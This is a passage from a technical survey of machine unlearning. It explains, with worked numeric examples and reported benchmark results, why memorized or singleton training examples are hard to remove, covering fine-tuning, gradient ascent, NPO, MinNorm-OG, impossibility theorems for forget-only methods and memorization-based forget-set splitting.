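Weight decay changes the single-feature example because it pulls every weight towards zero, including those the retained data don't affect. Suppose the trainer minimises the average of ½(prediction − label)² plus the penalty (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂² + w₃²). The second weight is then 5/(1 + 1000λ) at the end of original training, and each fine-tuning step of size 0.1 multiplies it by 1 − 0.1λ.

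| λ | Second weight after original training | Steps to erase 99% of it | First weight after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | never | 2 |
| 0.0001 | 4.5 | 460,000 | 2.00 |
| 0.001 | 2.5 | 46,000 | 2.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.45 | 4,600 | 1.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 460 | 1.82 |

Retraining from zero takes about 44 steps to bring the first weight within 1% of its final value, and the second weight is correct from the start. So fine-tuning is slower than retraining in every row, and about 10,000 times slower in the second row. Unlike the example of the mean, this one involves no extreme value.

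The penalty can't easily be both weak enough to allow memorization and strong enough to undo it quickly. The model keeps at least half of the label only if λ is at most 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. Shrinking the weight by a factor of e then takes at least n divided by the step size, or 10,000 steps here. A stronger penalty makes deletion easier mainly because the model never learned much of the label.

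Adding noise hides the label without erasing it. Suppose λ = 0 and each step adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every weight. The second weight then wanders at random, but its average stays at 5, compared with 0 in the reference run. The earlier standard requires noise ten times as large as this difference, which takes 250,000 steps to accumulate. By then the first weight is still close to 2, because the retained examples keep pulling it back, but predictions for any case with the second feature are meaningless.

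Noise and weight decay work better together because the decay shrinks the difference that the noise has to hide. At λ = 0.001, the combination reaches the same standard in about 13,000 steps, which is still far more than retraining needs. The same noise without decay would take 62,500 steps from the same starting weight.

### Looking for the simplest model that fits the retained data

Block and colleagues argue that these models need a different definition of the target. The original model fits the retain set perfectly, so low loss on that set can't distinguish it from a model trained without the deleted example. They define the target as the simplest model that fits the retain set, for example the one with the smallest weights. In the single-feature example, this definition rules out (2, 5, 0) and selects (2, 0, 0).

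To find this model without retraining, they use gradients of the model's predictions instead of its loss. A prediction's gradient is usually not zero even when the prediction is perfect, and it indicates which changes to the weights would alter that prediction. The method allows only changes at right angles to the prediction gradients of all the retained examples, so the predictions on those examples stay the same to a first approximation. Among those changes, it picks the one that makes the weights smallest.

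In the example, the prediction gradient of every retained example is (1, 0, 0). The part of (2, 5, 0) perpendicular to this gradient is (0, 5, 0). Subtracting that part gives the retrained model, (2, 0, 0), in one step. Block and colleagues prove that the method is exact for every linear model that fits its data.

For networks with several layers, a prediction's gradient describes only the effect of small changes to the weights. Block and colleagues give an example of a two-layer linear network where the unrestricted method picks a large change that meets all the conditions but makes the network output zero for every input, including the retained ones. They therefore penalize the size of the change or allow it only in certain layers. With a suitable restriction, the method is again exact for linear networks of any depth if "simplest" is judged by the layers' combined effect.

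The guarantee for a two-layer nonlinear network is weaker. If "simplest" means the fewest active units, the method finds a network that still fits the retain set, with no more active units than there are retained examples. Many networks could meet that description, so the guarantee doesn't show that the result is close to the retrained network.

The practical version, MinNorm-OG, alternates between this kind of step and ordinary training on the retain set. It needs at least some of the retained data, and it computes the permitted directions from only a small sample of each batch.

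In one test, Block and colleagues trained a small network on points from a sine curve and on points to be forgotten, which all had the value 1.5. After unlearning, they measured the largest distance between the network's output and the sine curve. The table gives medians over 20 trials.

| Method | After 100 passes | After 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the retain set | 1.85 | 1.58 |
| The same with weight decay | 1.67 | 1.29 |
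| Raising the loss on the forget set | 27.7 | 1,700 |
| MinNorm-OG | 1.07 | 0.84 |

After training on the retain set, the network still mostly fit the false points, as the theory predicts. Raising the loss on the forget set badly distorted the curve elsewhere. MinNorm-OG did best, but its error of 0.84 is still large for a curve that ranges from −1 to 1. The test also compares each method with the sine curve, which a retrained network might not reproduce perfectly either.

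Another test used red, green and grey copies of images, and the model had to predict both the object and the colour. The retain set contained only grey images, so a retrained model would predict grey for every image. Methods that trained only on the retain set often stayed close to the original model, which already classified grey images almost perfectly. MinNorm-OG best combined forgetting the colours with recognising the grey images, although every method lost accuracy on CIFAR-10.

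In a third test, colour alone distinguished the digits 0 and 1 in the retain set, but not in the full data. The original model had therefore learned their shapes, while a retrained model would rely on colour. Given 1% of the retained images, MinNorm-OG matched the retrained model's reliance on colour after five passes, with a median score of 100%. Ordinary training on the retain set reached 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. After ten passes, two of the competing methods also reached 100%, so MinNorm-OG's advantage here was mainly speed.

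The main uncertainty is whether the simplest model is the right target. For a linear model trained from zero, gradient descent finds the smallest weights that fit the data, so the simplest model and the retrained model are the same. Block and colleagues have no such result for deep networks, where the retrained model depends on the starting weights, the batches and the stopping rule. MinNorm-OG could therefore remove all trace of the forget set and still end up far from any model retraining would produce.

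### Influence, memorization and unusual inputs

The examples of the mean and the single feature show that an unusual record can have opposite effects. A model with few weights can't store the outlier separately. When one of the thousand numbers was a million, the mean was 1,000, which is so far from the outlier that the model clearly hadn't memorized it. But the outlier had moved every other prediction by 1,000. In the single-feature example, the model memorized the label perfectly, and the predictions for the other 999 examples didn't change.

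Fine-tuning works in the first case because the displaced model fits the retained data poorly, so training on that data moves it back. It fails in the second because the original model already fits the retained data. Both examples have large gradients during training, so the privacy loss can be high in both cases. The privacy loss measures how much there is to remove, but the amount each step removes depends on the curvature of the retain-set loss and on the noise.

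This may also explain why fine-tuning worked well for Sepahvand and colleagues but poorly for Block and colleagues. The CIFAR-10 forget sets came from the same ten classes as the retained images, so the two sets probably shared most features, and training on one would also change predictions on the other. Block and colleagues chose forget sets with colours or combinations that the retain set lacked. The two groups also used different measures and training settings, so the comparison is only suggestive.

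Robust training would avoid the problem in the single-feature example, but only by preventing the model from learning the feature. For the second weight, 999 of the gradients are zero and one is not. Discarding the largest and smallest values removes the nonzero gradient, so the weight stays at zero and deletion has nothing to undo. But the model then gets the odd example wrong, along with any future case like it. The trimming rule would discard that gradient whether the example was corrupted or useful.

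An example with unusual inputs isn't always highly memorized. Suppose the odd example has both the first and the second feature. If its label is 5, the model fits it with weights of (2, 3, 0), so the second weight stores the part of the label that the other examples don't predict. If its label is 2, deleting it leaves the weights at (2, 0, 0), even though no other example has both features.

An example that looks ordinary can also be hard to delete. A mislabelled photograph can look ordinary, but a network that fits it must memorize the wrong label. The outliers in Allouah and colleagues' regression test also had ordinary inputs and unusual labels. To find hard deletions, an owner therefore needs to know how well the rest of the data predict each label. Measuring how unusual the input looks can't provide this information.

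## Are the trained model and the deleted examples enough to work from?

An owner can fine-tune on the retain set only if they still have it and have enough compute to train on it. For a language model trained on trillions of words, revisiting even a small fraction of them can take too much compute. Someone who downloads an open model usually has the weights and none of the training data. Many unlearning methods for language models are therefore *forget-only*, meaning they use only the trained model and the forget set. Other methods add a modest sample of retained text.

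### Running training backwards

The simplest forget-only method is gradient ascent, which reverses the direction of the training steps to raise the loss on the forget set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Negative Preference Optimization* why this tends to diverge. In a simple classifier, the update from an example is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. Training updates shrink as p approaches 1, but ascent updates grow as p falls and stay near their maximum size once p is close to 0, so the weights keep moving long after the model has stopped predicting the label.

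Negative preference optimization, or NPO, multiplies each example's gradient by the weight

2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β),

where p₀ is the probability under the original model and β is a positive setting. This weight starts at 1 and fades towards 0 as p falls far below p₀. Zhang and colleagues proved for a form of logistic regression that the distance from the original model grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with its logarithm under NPO.

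The table follows one example in a model whose single weight equals the log-odds of the correct label, ln(p/(1 − p)). The step size is 0.1 and β is 1.

| Steps | Weight under ascent | p under ascent | Weight under NPO | p under NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | 95% | 2.9 | 95% |
| 100 | 2.3 | 91% | 2.3 | 91% |
| 240 | −2.0 | 11% | −0.6 | 36% |
| 300 | −7.9 | 0.04% | −2.2 | 10% |
| 10,000 | −978 | almost 0 | −7.6 | 0.05% |

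If no similar examples remain in the data, the retrained model might give the deleted example's label a probability of 10%, and ascent should stop after about 240 steps and NPO after about 300. If similar examples do remain, the retrained model might give the label 90%, and both methods should stop after about 110 steps. NPO makes overshooting slower and less destructive, but neither method provides a way to find the right stopping point.

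Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on TOFU, a benchmark of question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. After training a language model with 7 billion parameters on all 200, they tried to remove some of them. Under gradient ascent, the match with the retrained model improved briefly and then collapsed, and the model began to produce gibberish. When they removed 10% of the authors, only NPO combined with training on retained data kept the model useful while passing a statistical comparison with the retrained model. (Passing means only that the test found no clear difference.)

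The retained data helped with forgetting as well as general performance. As Zhang and colleagues raised its weight in the loss from 0 to 2, the unlearned model came closer to the retrained one on the forget set, but a weight of 5 made the match worse. They suggest that the retained data preserved the form of the answers while NPO removed the facts.

### When raising the loss is the wrong goal

A retrained model often does well on the forget set. If the forget set is chosen at random, the retrained model should be about as accurate on it as on new examples, because it was trained on neither. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) shows that the retrained model's accuracy on a random forget set of m examples differs from its test accuracy by at least t with probability at most 2e^(−2mt²). For 1,000 examples, the probability of a difference of at least five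 percentage points is at most about 1.3%. A retrained model with 90% test accuracy should therefore classify roughly 85 to 95% of the forget set correctly, and pushing the original model's accuracy on the forget set much lower than that moves it away from the retrained model.

Ascent can also move the weights in the wrong direction from the first step. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues analyse a linear classifier in which each feature always points to the same label. With their loss and a penalty of strength 1, the weight w on a feature satisfies w·e^w = s, where s is the share of training examples that have the feature. Suppose 80% of the 900 retained examples have the feature, but only 40% of the 100 deleted ones do. The overall share is then 76%, which gives an original weight of 0.473. Retraining would raise the weight to 0.490, because the feature is more common among the retained examples,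 but ascent would lower it.

Gradient ascent on the forget set lowers this weight instead. Adding descent on the retain set doesn't solve the problem, because the combined method settles at 0.297. The original model is closer to the retrained one than any model along the way, so no choice of stopping point helps.

The same paper compares 100 unlearned networks with 100 retrained ones on the small CIFAR-10 photographs. Most runs of ascent, with or without descent on retained data, either left the network almost unchanged or broke it. A few runs seemed to remove ten random images. But finding those runs required trying many learning rates and stopping times and comparing the results with the retrained networks, which an owner who needs a shortcut doesn't have.

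### Two datasets that give the same model

A better update rule might avoid these failures, but only if the retrained model can be worked out from the original model and the forget set. Radić and colleagues prove that sometimes it can't. In their simplest case, a learner labels points on a line by placing a threshold at the leftmost positive example and labeling every point at or to the right of it positive.

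| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive examples | 3, 5, 12 | 3, 10, 12 |
| Trained threshold | 3 | 3 |
| Threshold after retraining without 3 | 5 | 10 |

In both cases, a forget-only method receives the same inputs, a threshold of 3 and a request to delete 3. Its output must therefore have the same distribution in both, although the correct answer is 5 in one and 10 in the other. Randomness doesn't help, because any probability the method places near 5 can't also be placed near 10.

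To turn this into a lower bound on ε, suppose that on an empty request the method leaves the threshold within two units of its old value 99% of the time. Then 99% of the time, the reference output is within two units of 5 for dataset A and within two units of 10 for dataset B. These ranges don't overlap, so the unlearned output must fall outside at least one of them at least half the time. The reference output falls outside its range only 1% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is at least 50, so with δ = 0, ε must be at least ln 50, or about 3.9. Keeping ε at 1 would require a δ of at least 0.47.

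The general theorem covers N datasets that produce the same model but have well-separated retrained models. Let u be the probability that an empty request moves a model by more than a chosen distance, smaller than half the separation. For a large Rényi order α, the bound is approximately

ε ≥ max{ln(N(1 − u)), ln((N − 1)/(Nu))}.

If the next positive example could be at any of 1,000 well-separated positions and u is 0.01, ε must be at least 6.9. The owner can lower the bound by adding enough noise to make all the candidates hard to tell apart, but the noise would also affect models with no deletions.

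These are worst-case results. In dataset A, deleting 5 or 12 leaves the threshold at 3, so the method can return the original model. Only deleting the example that determines the threshold is a problem. But the same ambiguity arises in the earlier linear example with a unique feature, where the deleted label should disappear from the weights only if no retained example supports it. Whether an example is a singleton depends on the retain set, and a model that fits the example perfectly may look the same whether or not it is one.

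Radić and colleagues also apply the theorem to hard-margin support vector machines, which separate two classes with the smallest weight vector that gives every example a score of at least 1 on its correct side. Suppose the forget set is the point (0.01, 0), labelled positive. In the first dataset, the other examples are a positive point at (0.01, 0.01) and a negative one at (−0.01, −0.01). In the second, they are a positive point at (0.01, −0.01) and a negative one at (−0.01, 0.01). The trained weights are (100, 0) in both cases. Retraining without the forget set gives (50, 50) for the first dataset and (50, −50) for the second, and these two weight vectors are 100 units apart.

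If the method adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each weight when the deletion request is empty, the theorem requires an ε of at least about 277 in this example. Moving the points closer to the origin increases the separation between the two retrained weight vectors without limit, so no fixed amount of noise gives a finite ε that holds for every dataset. If the learner returns only the direction of the weight vector, the separation is bounded, but the two retrained directions are still at right angles.

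Strong convexity doesn't remove the ambiguity either. In another of their examples, a ridge regression fits one number to a category with equally many labels of +1 and −1. The fitted number is 0 however many examples there are. With a penalty of 1, deleting a +1 should change the number to −0.5 if the category had one pair of labels and to −0.17 if it had three, but a forget-only method cannot recover the count. With 1,000 pairs, the correct answer is −0.0005, and a little noise would hide the difference. The missing information matters only when the possible retrained models are far apart compared with the noise the owner can tolerate.

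### How much a model would have to remember

If a forget-only method works for every request, the trained model must contain whatever the method needs. Radić and colleagues measure what the model contains with mutual information, the number of bits that the model reveals about its training data. Suppose the threshold learner has n = 1,000 examples and N = 1,024,000 possible positions, divided into 1,000 blocks of 1,024. Each block contains one example at a random position, and the negative examples are to the left of the positive ones. The trained threshold reveals the position of one example within its block, which is log₂(N/n) = 10 bits.

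Suppose the owner wants to be able to delete any group of up to m = 100 examples. One request removes the leftmost positive example, another removes the leftmost two, and so on. Negative examples fill each request up to 100. The correct threshold after each request is the leftmost remaining positive example, a different one each time, and the deleted examples give no information about its position. A model that supports all 100 of these requests must therefore contain about 100 × 10 = 1,000 bits.

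In general, the requirement is of order m·log(N/n) bits if n is at least 2m. Allowing for error lowers it only a little. With a Rényi ε of 1 at order 50 and a 1% chance that an empty request changes the threshold, the bound is still about 950 bits. For groups of up to 500 examples, it is about 4,800 bits, almost half of the 10,000 bits in all the positions combined.

The threshold is a single number between 1 and 1,024,000, which holds only about 20 bits, so the learner would have to store something else as well. A list of the 101 leftmost positive examples would let it find the new threshold after any one request of up to 100 deletions, but later requests could remove every example on the list.

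Ordinary training discards almost everything about the 999 people whose examples don't set the threshold. Ironically for privacy, a model that allowed any of them to be deleted later without the original data would have to store far more about them, including those who never ask for deletion. At the other extreme, a model that contained its entire training set would make forget-only unlearning trivial, because the owner could extract the data, remove the forget set and retrain.

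Moving the information out of the model doesn't remove the need to store it. Cherapanamjeri, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *The Space Complexity of Learning-Unlearning Algorithms*, count everything a system keeps for later deletions, whether inside the model or elsewhere. They study the simpler task of checking whether any rule of a given kind fits all the remaining data. For thresholds on a line, the rightmost negative and leftmost positive examples are enough, even as new data arrive. But if people can delete any number of examples, the required storage grows in proportion to n. With a fixed limit on the number of deletions, it can grow more slowly for many kinds of rule.

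A proof in *Ticketed Learning-Unlearning Schemes* (2023) uses duplicates to show why correct deletion can require storage. Its dataset contains either one or two copies of each record. Deleting one copy removes the record completely if it was the only one, and otherwise changes nothing important. For a million records, a system that always responds correctly needs on the order of a million bits to keep track of which records have duplicates.

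### The order of training

Two models trained on the same data can also respond differently to the same unlearning procedure. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies models trained in stages, as most language models are. In a one-weight version of the paper's linear regression, the weight starts at 0. Stage A has one example with the label 1, stage B has one with the label 0, and each stage moves the weight halfway from its current value to that stage's label.

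Training on A and then B gives a weight of 0.5 and then 0.25, while training on B and then A gives 0 and then 0.5. If the owner has to delete B, the retrained model has a weight of 0.5 either way. Each step of gradient ascent on B's example, with a step size of 0.05, multiplies the weight by 1.1.

| Ascent steps | Trained on A, then B | Trained on B, then A | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
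| 7 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 29 | 59 | 0.50 |

Seven ascent steps are right for one model but ruin the other, which needed no change. Yu and colleagues proved that in linear regression with more weights than examples, the predictions of two such models eventually diverge exponentially as the number of ascent steps grows. The difference between their weights grows in every direction that the forget set's inputs cover and stays the same in all others. As the models diverge, at most one of them can remain close to any fixed target. Even if each order had its own retrained model as a target, the two unlearned models could not both stay close to their targets, because the retrained models would stay a fixed distance apart.

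This theorem is narrower than the result for thresholds. It rules out applying the same gradient ascent to both models, but their weights differ, so a more sophisticated forget-only method might tell them apart and treat them differently. The threshold result rules out every forget-only method, because the models there are identical but have different correct answers.

Yu and colleagues tested the effect on five Llama and Qwen language models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model in four stages: following instructions, facts about invented authors, mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. The refusal stage came first, second, third or last, while the other three kept their order, so retraining without the refusals follows the same procedure in all four cases. They then tried to unlearn the refusals with gradient ascent, NPO or a simplified version of NPO.

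The results differed within a few steps, even between some models that started with nearly identical predictions. Under gradient ascent, the loss of mathematical accuracy in the two largest models varied across training orders by 24 percentage points for the 13-billion-parameter Llama model and 28 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Unlearning was usually slowest when refusal training had come last. This was true in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. Yu and colleagues mention one exception, but their results contain two. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of refusals by 14.9 when refusal training came first, but by only 2.9 when it came last. In the largest Qwen model, gradient ascent and NPO made refusals slightly more likely when refusal training came last.

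Training order also affected whether a model forgot an answer or only one wording of it. In a smaller test, Yu and colleagues taught a model a refusal and two wordings of the same unsafe answer, in six different orders, and then applied unlearning to one of the wordings. In four of the orders, only that wording became less likely, while in the other two, both wordings did.

The experiments don't include retrained models, so they show that the outcomes differ but not which was closest to the target. They also concern the order of training, whereas *When Is Deletion Ordering Tractable?* (2026) studies the order in which an owner carries out several deletions.

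### What other information can do

These results concern what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining, where the goal is to match the retrained model. They do not rule out a forget-only method that aims only to suppress some content. *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) reports a forget-only method that does well on four language-model benchmarks. In each text to be forgotten, the method finds the words to which the model gave the lowest probability, such as names and dates, and trains the model to make them less likely. For the other words, it trains the model to keep its original predictions.

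On a benchmark of news articles, this lowered the overlap between the model's continuations of articles in the forget set and the real text from 0.58 to 0.20, almost the same as the retrained model's 0.21. But the model scored 0.39 on knowledge it should have kept, compared with 0.55 for the retrained model.

Retained data can resolve the ambiguity completely, because the next positive example is easy to find with all of dataset A or B. A sample may not be enough. A random 1% of the retain set has only a 1% chance of including the example that should set the new threshold, but it would give a good estimate of how many examples a large category contains, which is all the ridge regression needs. How much retained data a method requires therefore depends on whether broad averages or a few particular examples determine the retrained model.

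Stored training state can also help. The Newton step uses a saved Hessian, which in the ridge example contains exactly the missing counts. Neither impossibility result applies to certified methods that use such information or train on the retain set. Yu and colleagues also exclude methods that change the original training to prepare for deletion. An owner without the original data can sometimes use similar public data, but the result depends on how well those data represent the originals.

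Even when the forget set contains the information needed for unlearning, using it can take almost as long as retraining. In *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) construct data in which one simple feature predicts every label. A more complex feature also predicts the labels of the retained examples, but in a small forget set it is much stronger and predicts the wrong labels. The retained examples and the forget set have opposite effects on how the network learns the complex feature, and these effects cancel, so the original network learns only the simple one. A network retrained without the forget set relies almost entirely on the complex feature, which the original network never learned.

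Gradient ascent eventually finds the complex feature, because the forget set is a reversed image of the retained data. But in some versions of the construction, it needs almost as many steps as retraining to reach the same balance between the simple and complex features. Training on random labels for the forget set never reaches that balance, even with fine-tuning on retained data. If the forget set is 1% of the data, the simple feature ends up about 50 times as strong as the complex one, whereas with retraining the ratio approaches zero.

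We don't know how often missing information is the main obstacle for large networks. They can store far more information than a single threshold can, and they memorize much of their training data, so their weights may already contain much of what a forget-only method needs. Radić and colleagues leave open whether any method could extract that information reliably enough to certify a deletion.

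## Do experiments find memorized examples harder to remove?

In theory, memorized examples should be hard to remove for two reasons. The starting gap is large, because a retrained model would often get them wrong, and training on the retained data may do little to close it. Testing this on deep networks requires measuring the remaining gap, and the usual measures can miss the memorized examples.

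### Measuring the remaining gap

The simplest check is to train a few models without the forget set and see whether the unlearned model matches their accuracy on the forget set, the retain set and new data.

A finer check is membership inference, or guessing from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training data. In tests of unlearning, an attacker tries to distinguish deleted examples from examples never used in training. If the unlearned and retrained models have the same distribution, no attacker can be right more than half the time. But Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* that a weak attacker may also do no better than chance when the unlearning was poor.

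Papers on unlearning commonly use a "population" attack, which applies one rule to every example, such as a cut-off on the model's confidence in the correct label. A per-example attack uses a separate rule for each example. To attack one photograph, the attacker trains many models with it, unlearns it from each, and trains many others without it. The attacker then records each model's log-odds for the photograph's correct label, fits a bell curve to each group's log-odds, and checks which curve better matches the log-odds from the model under attack.

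Suppose the log-odds for two photographs vary between models with a standard deviation of 1, around these averages.

| Photograph | Never trained on | Trained on, then unlearned |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | 4 | 6 |
| Odd | −3 | −1 |

The attacker is right 84% of the time on both photographs when using a separate cut-off for each, at 5 and −2. A single cut-off gives at best 84% on one photograph and 50% on the other, or 67% overall.

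Hayes and colleagues trained 256 networks, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 photographs, and ran each unlearning method on 40 different forget sets per network, each with 200 images from the same class. Before unlearning, both kinds of attack were right more than 78% of the time. The per-example attack showed that the population attack substantially overstated the protection from the two strongest unlearning methods. The population attack's accuracy against those methods fell below 55%, which suggested nearly complete deletion. Some unlearning methods made some deleted images harder to identify but others easier. With the two strongest methods, more than half of the retained images also became easier to identify as training data.

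Part of the problem is that methods remove different images at different rates, so any single stopping point is too early for some and too late for others. Hayes and colleagues tried a simple way of choosing a stopping point for each image, but it didn't improve protection.

One can also measure the divergence between the two distributions of outputs directly. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the limit of the Rényi divergence as α approaches 1, is 2 for each photograph in the table. Unlike an attack's accuracy, which can't exceed 100%, the divergence keeps growing as the distributions move apart. But estimating it reliably requires many models of both kinds.

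### How an average can hide ten memorized examples

Suppose an owner deletes 1,000 examples. The unlearned model behaves exactly like a retrained one on 990 of them. The other ten are singletons that remain as strongly memorized as before.

| | 990 ordinary examples | 10 memorized examples | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of retrained models | 90% | 5% | 89.15% |
| Accuracy of unlearned models | 90% | 95% | 90.05% |
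| Accuracy of a per-example attack | 50% | 95% | 50.45% |

The overall accuracies differ by less than one point, which could easily be normal variation between training runs. If the unlearned model also got nine more of the ordinary examples wrong, the difference would disappear. An average over the forget set is therefore not enough to reveal the problem, even when it comes from a per-example attack, but the results for the worst 1% of examples would reveal it.

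These tests can show that unlearning failed, but they can't prove that it succeeded. Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, use the fact that any score g between 0 and 1, calculated from a model, gives a lower limit on ε when δ = 0:

ε ≥ |ln(average g over unlearned models) − ln(average g over retrained models)|.

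The earlier calculation from a single prediction is a special case. A small difference on one score doesn't rule out a larger difference on another score.

Outside auditors have the further problem that the weights alone can't prove deletion, as Thudi and colleagues showed. Per-example tests avoid this problem because they test the whole procedure, but they require the auditor to run the owner's training and unlearning methods many times on similar data. An auditor who receives only the finished model may find evidence that an example is still there, but finding none doesn't prove that the owner deleted it.

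### Forget sets sorted by memorization

In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) conducted the first systematic study of why some forget sets are harder to unlearn than others. They estimated a memorization score for every training image in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. From each collection, they built three forget sets of 3,000 images each: those with the lowest scores, those with scores closest to 0.5, and those with the highest scores.

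They rated each unlearning method with a "tug-of-war" score,

(1 − d_forget) × (1 − d_retain) × (1 − d_test),

where each d is the difference in accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models on that set of images. A score of 1 means that all three accuracies match. For example, the original CIFAR-10 network classified all of the most memorized images correctly, while retrained networks got only 23.4% of them right. The two were equally accurate on the retain set and differed by 1.4 points on test images. Doing nothing therefore scored 0.234 × 1 × 0.986, or 0.23.

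The CIFAR-10 scores were as follows.

| Method | Least memorized | Middle | Most memorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Gradient ascent on the forget set | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| Ascent plus descent on the retain set | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| SCRUB | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Random relabelling | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
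| SalUn | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

SCRUB pushes the model's predictions away from the original model's on the forget set while keeping them close on the retain set. Random relabelling trains the model on random labels for the forget set, and SalUn does the same but changes only the weights that matter most for those examples.

Most methods did worse as memorization increased. For the least memorized images, doing nothing worked as well as any method, because retrained networks had learned from similar images and still classified 99.7% of them correctly. SalUn lowered that accuracy to 81%, so it removed knowledge that a retrained network would have had. It also made these images conspicuous, with a membership attack classifying 96% of them as unseen, compared with 1% for retrained networks.

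The two relabelling methods did best on the most memorized images because they lowered accuracy sharply, roughly as retraining does on those images. This pattern did not hold for CIFAR-100, where SalUn's score fell from 0.96 on the least memorized images to 0.54 on the most memorized ones. Ascent plus descent did best on the most memorized CIFAR-100 images, scoring 0.89.

But a low score can mean either that a method removed little or that there was more to remove. The accuracies behind the CIFAR-10 table help distinguish these cases. Fine-tuning closed 65% of the gap in forget-set accuracy between the original and retrained networks on the middle set, and 71% on the most memorized set. For ascent plus descent, the figures were 45% and 67%. So these two methods removed at least as large a share of the gap for the most memorized images, but more remained because the starting gap was almost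 three times as large. Some other methods closed a smaller share of the gap on the most memorized set. Plain ascent, for example, closed 27% on the middle set and 19% on the most memorized one.

### Entanglement with the retained data

Zhao and colleagues also varied how much the forget and retain sets were mixed in the network's internal representation of the images. Their *entanglement score* divides the spread of images within the two sets by the distance of the sets' averages from the overall average, so it is high when the sets occupy the same region. To build forget sets with different scores, they ranked images by distance from the centre of all the training data and took each set of 3,000 from a different part of the ranking.

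Every method scored worse on the most entangled set than on the least entangled one. On CIFAR-10, the score fell only from 0.95 to 0.91 for fine-tuning and from 0.94 to 0.92 for SCRUB, but from 0.77 to 0.44 for random relabelling. Zhao and colleagues suggest that forcing a wrong label on a deleted image also changes the labels the model gives to retained images close to it.

This can explain only part of the drop. After random relabelling of the most entangled set, accuracy was 92% on the retain set, eight points below retraining, and 32% on the forget set, compared with 77% for retrained networks. Most of the lost score therefore came from forgetting the deleted images too thoroughly. With SalUn, accuracy on the retain set hardly changed.

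The experiment doesn't fully separate entanglement from memorization either. The average memorization score rose from 0.08 in the least entangled CIFAR-10 set to 0.39 in the most entangled one, so the starting gap grew too. The two are still different properties. Among the three sets chosen by memorization, the most memorized images were the least entangled with the retained data.

### Splitting the forget set

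A real forget set usually mixes examples that can be unlearned without changing the model with others that require a large change. Zhao and colleagues therefore proposed RUM, a procedure that splits the forget set by memorization score and unlearns each part in turn. At each step, the parts not yet unlearned count as retained data. The owner can use the same unlearning method for every part or a different one for each.

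They tested this on forget sets of 3,000 images, with 1,000 from each level of memorization. As a control, they split the same images into three random parts. The table gives tug-of-war scores.

| Dataset and method | All at once | Random split | Split by memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuning | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10, ascent plus descent | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10, SalUn | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
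| CIFAR-100, fine-tuning | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-100, ascent plus descent | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.92 |

The random split never helped and usually did harm, so the improvement didn't come from working in smaller batches. The best CIFAR-10 result, 0.97, came from doing nothing to unlearn the least memorized images, fine-tuning for the middle group and using SalUn for the most memorized. But Zhao and colleagues chose this combination after seeing which methods came closest to retrained networks on the same dataset. If retraining is too expensive, a model's owner can't make that comparison and has to assume that the same combination will work on other data.

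When SalUn handled all three parts, its first step again lowered accuracy on the least memorized images too far, but the later steps reversed most of the damage. The network could probably relearn those labels from similar retained images, which is also why the images needed no deletion step.

Calculating true memorization scores for CIFAR-100 takes about as much computation as 3,300 retrainings, based on the timings in *Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning* (Zhao and Triantafillou, 2024). Zhao and Triantafillou also tested faster substitutes. The best match was the network's confidence in the correct label, averaged over all of training, which had a rank correlation with the true scores of −0.80 on CIFAR-10 and −0.91 on CIFAR-100. Recording this confidence takes 8 to 17% of the time needed for retraining, and the model's owner has to do it during the original training.

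To calculate another substitute, the owner trains the finished network a little further on new data and measures how much its prediction for each original example changes. This substitute's correlation with the true scores was only 0.62 to 0.67, but it still worked well for splitting forget sets. Splitting CIFAR-100 forget sets by the confidence measure raised the score of ascent plus descent from 0.82 to 0.89. It also roughly doubled the running time, from about 370 to 774 seconds, but retraining took 6,255 seconds.

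These experiments used convolutional networks, an older design for image recognition. Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou (2026), in *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers*, repeated the splitting test on newer networks already trained on a large image collection. With ascent plus descent on CIFAR-100, splitting raised the tug-of-war score from 0.89 to 0.93 in the first design they compared, from 0.85 to 0.98 in the second and from 0.83 to 0.94 in the third. The first design showed no improvement when they replaced forget-set accuracy with a membership test. Each forget set mixed all three levels of memorization, so these scores support splitting but don't show how much harder the memorized images were to remove.

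The benchmark also suggests that pretraining can shrink the starting gap. On CIFAR-10, a retrained convolutional network classified 50% of the forget set correctly, while a retrained transformer classified 94% correctly. The comparison is rough because the forget sets depended on each network's confidence. On CIFAR-100, the figures were much closer, at 64% and 69%. Pretrained features therefore seem to reduce the importance of individual training images much more when the task is simple than when there are many similar classes. The retrained transformers started from the same pretrained weights as the originals, so the benchmark covers only images used after pretraining.

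### Memorized text that needs more steps but does less damage

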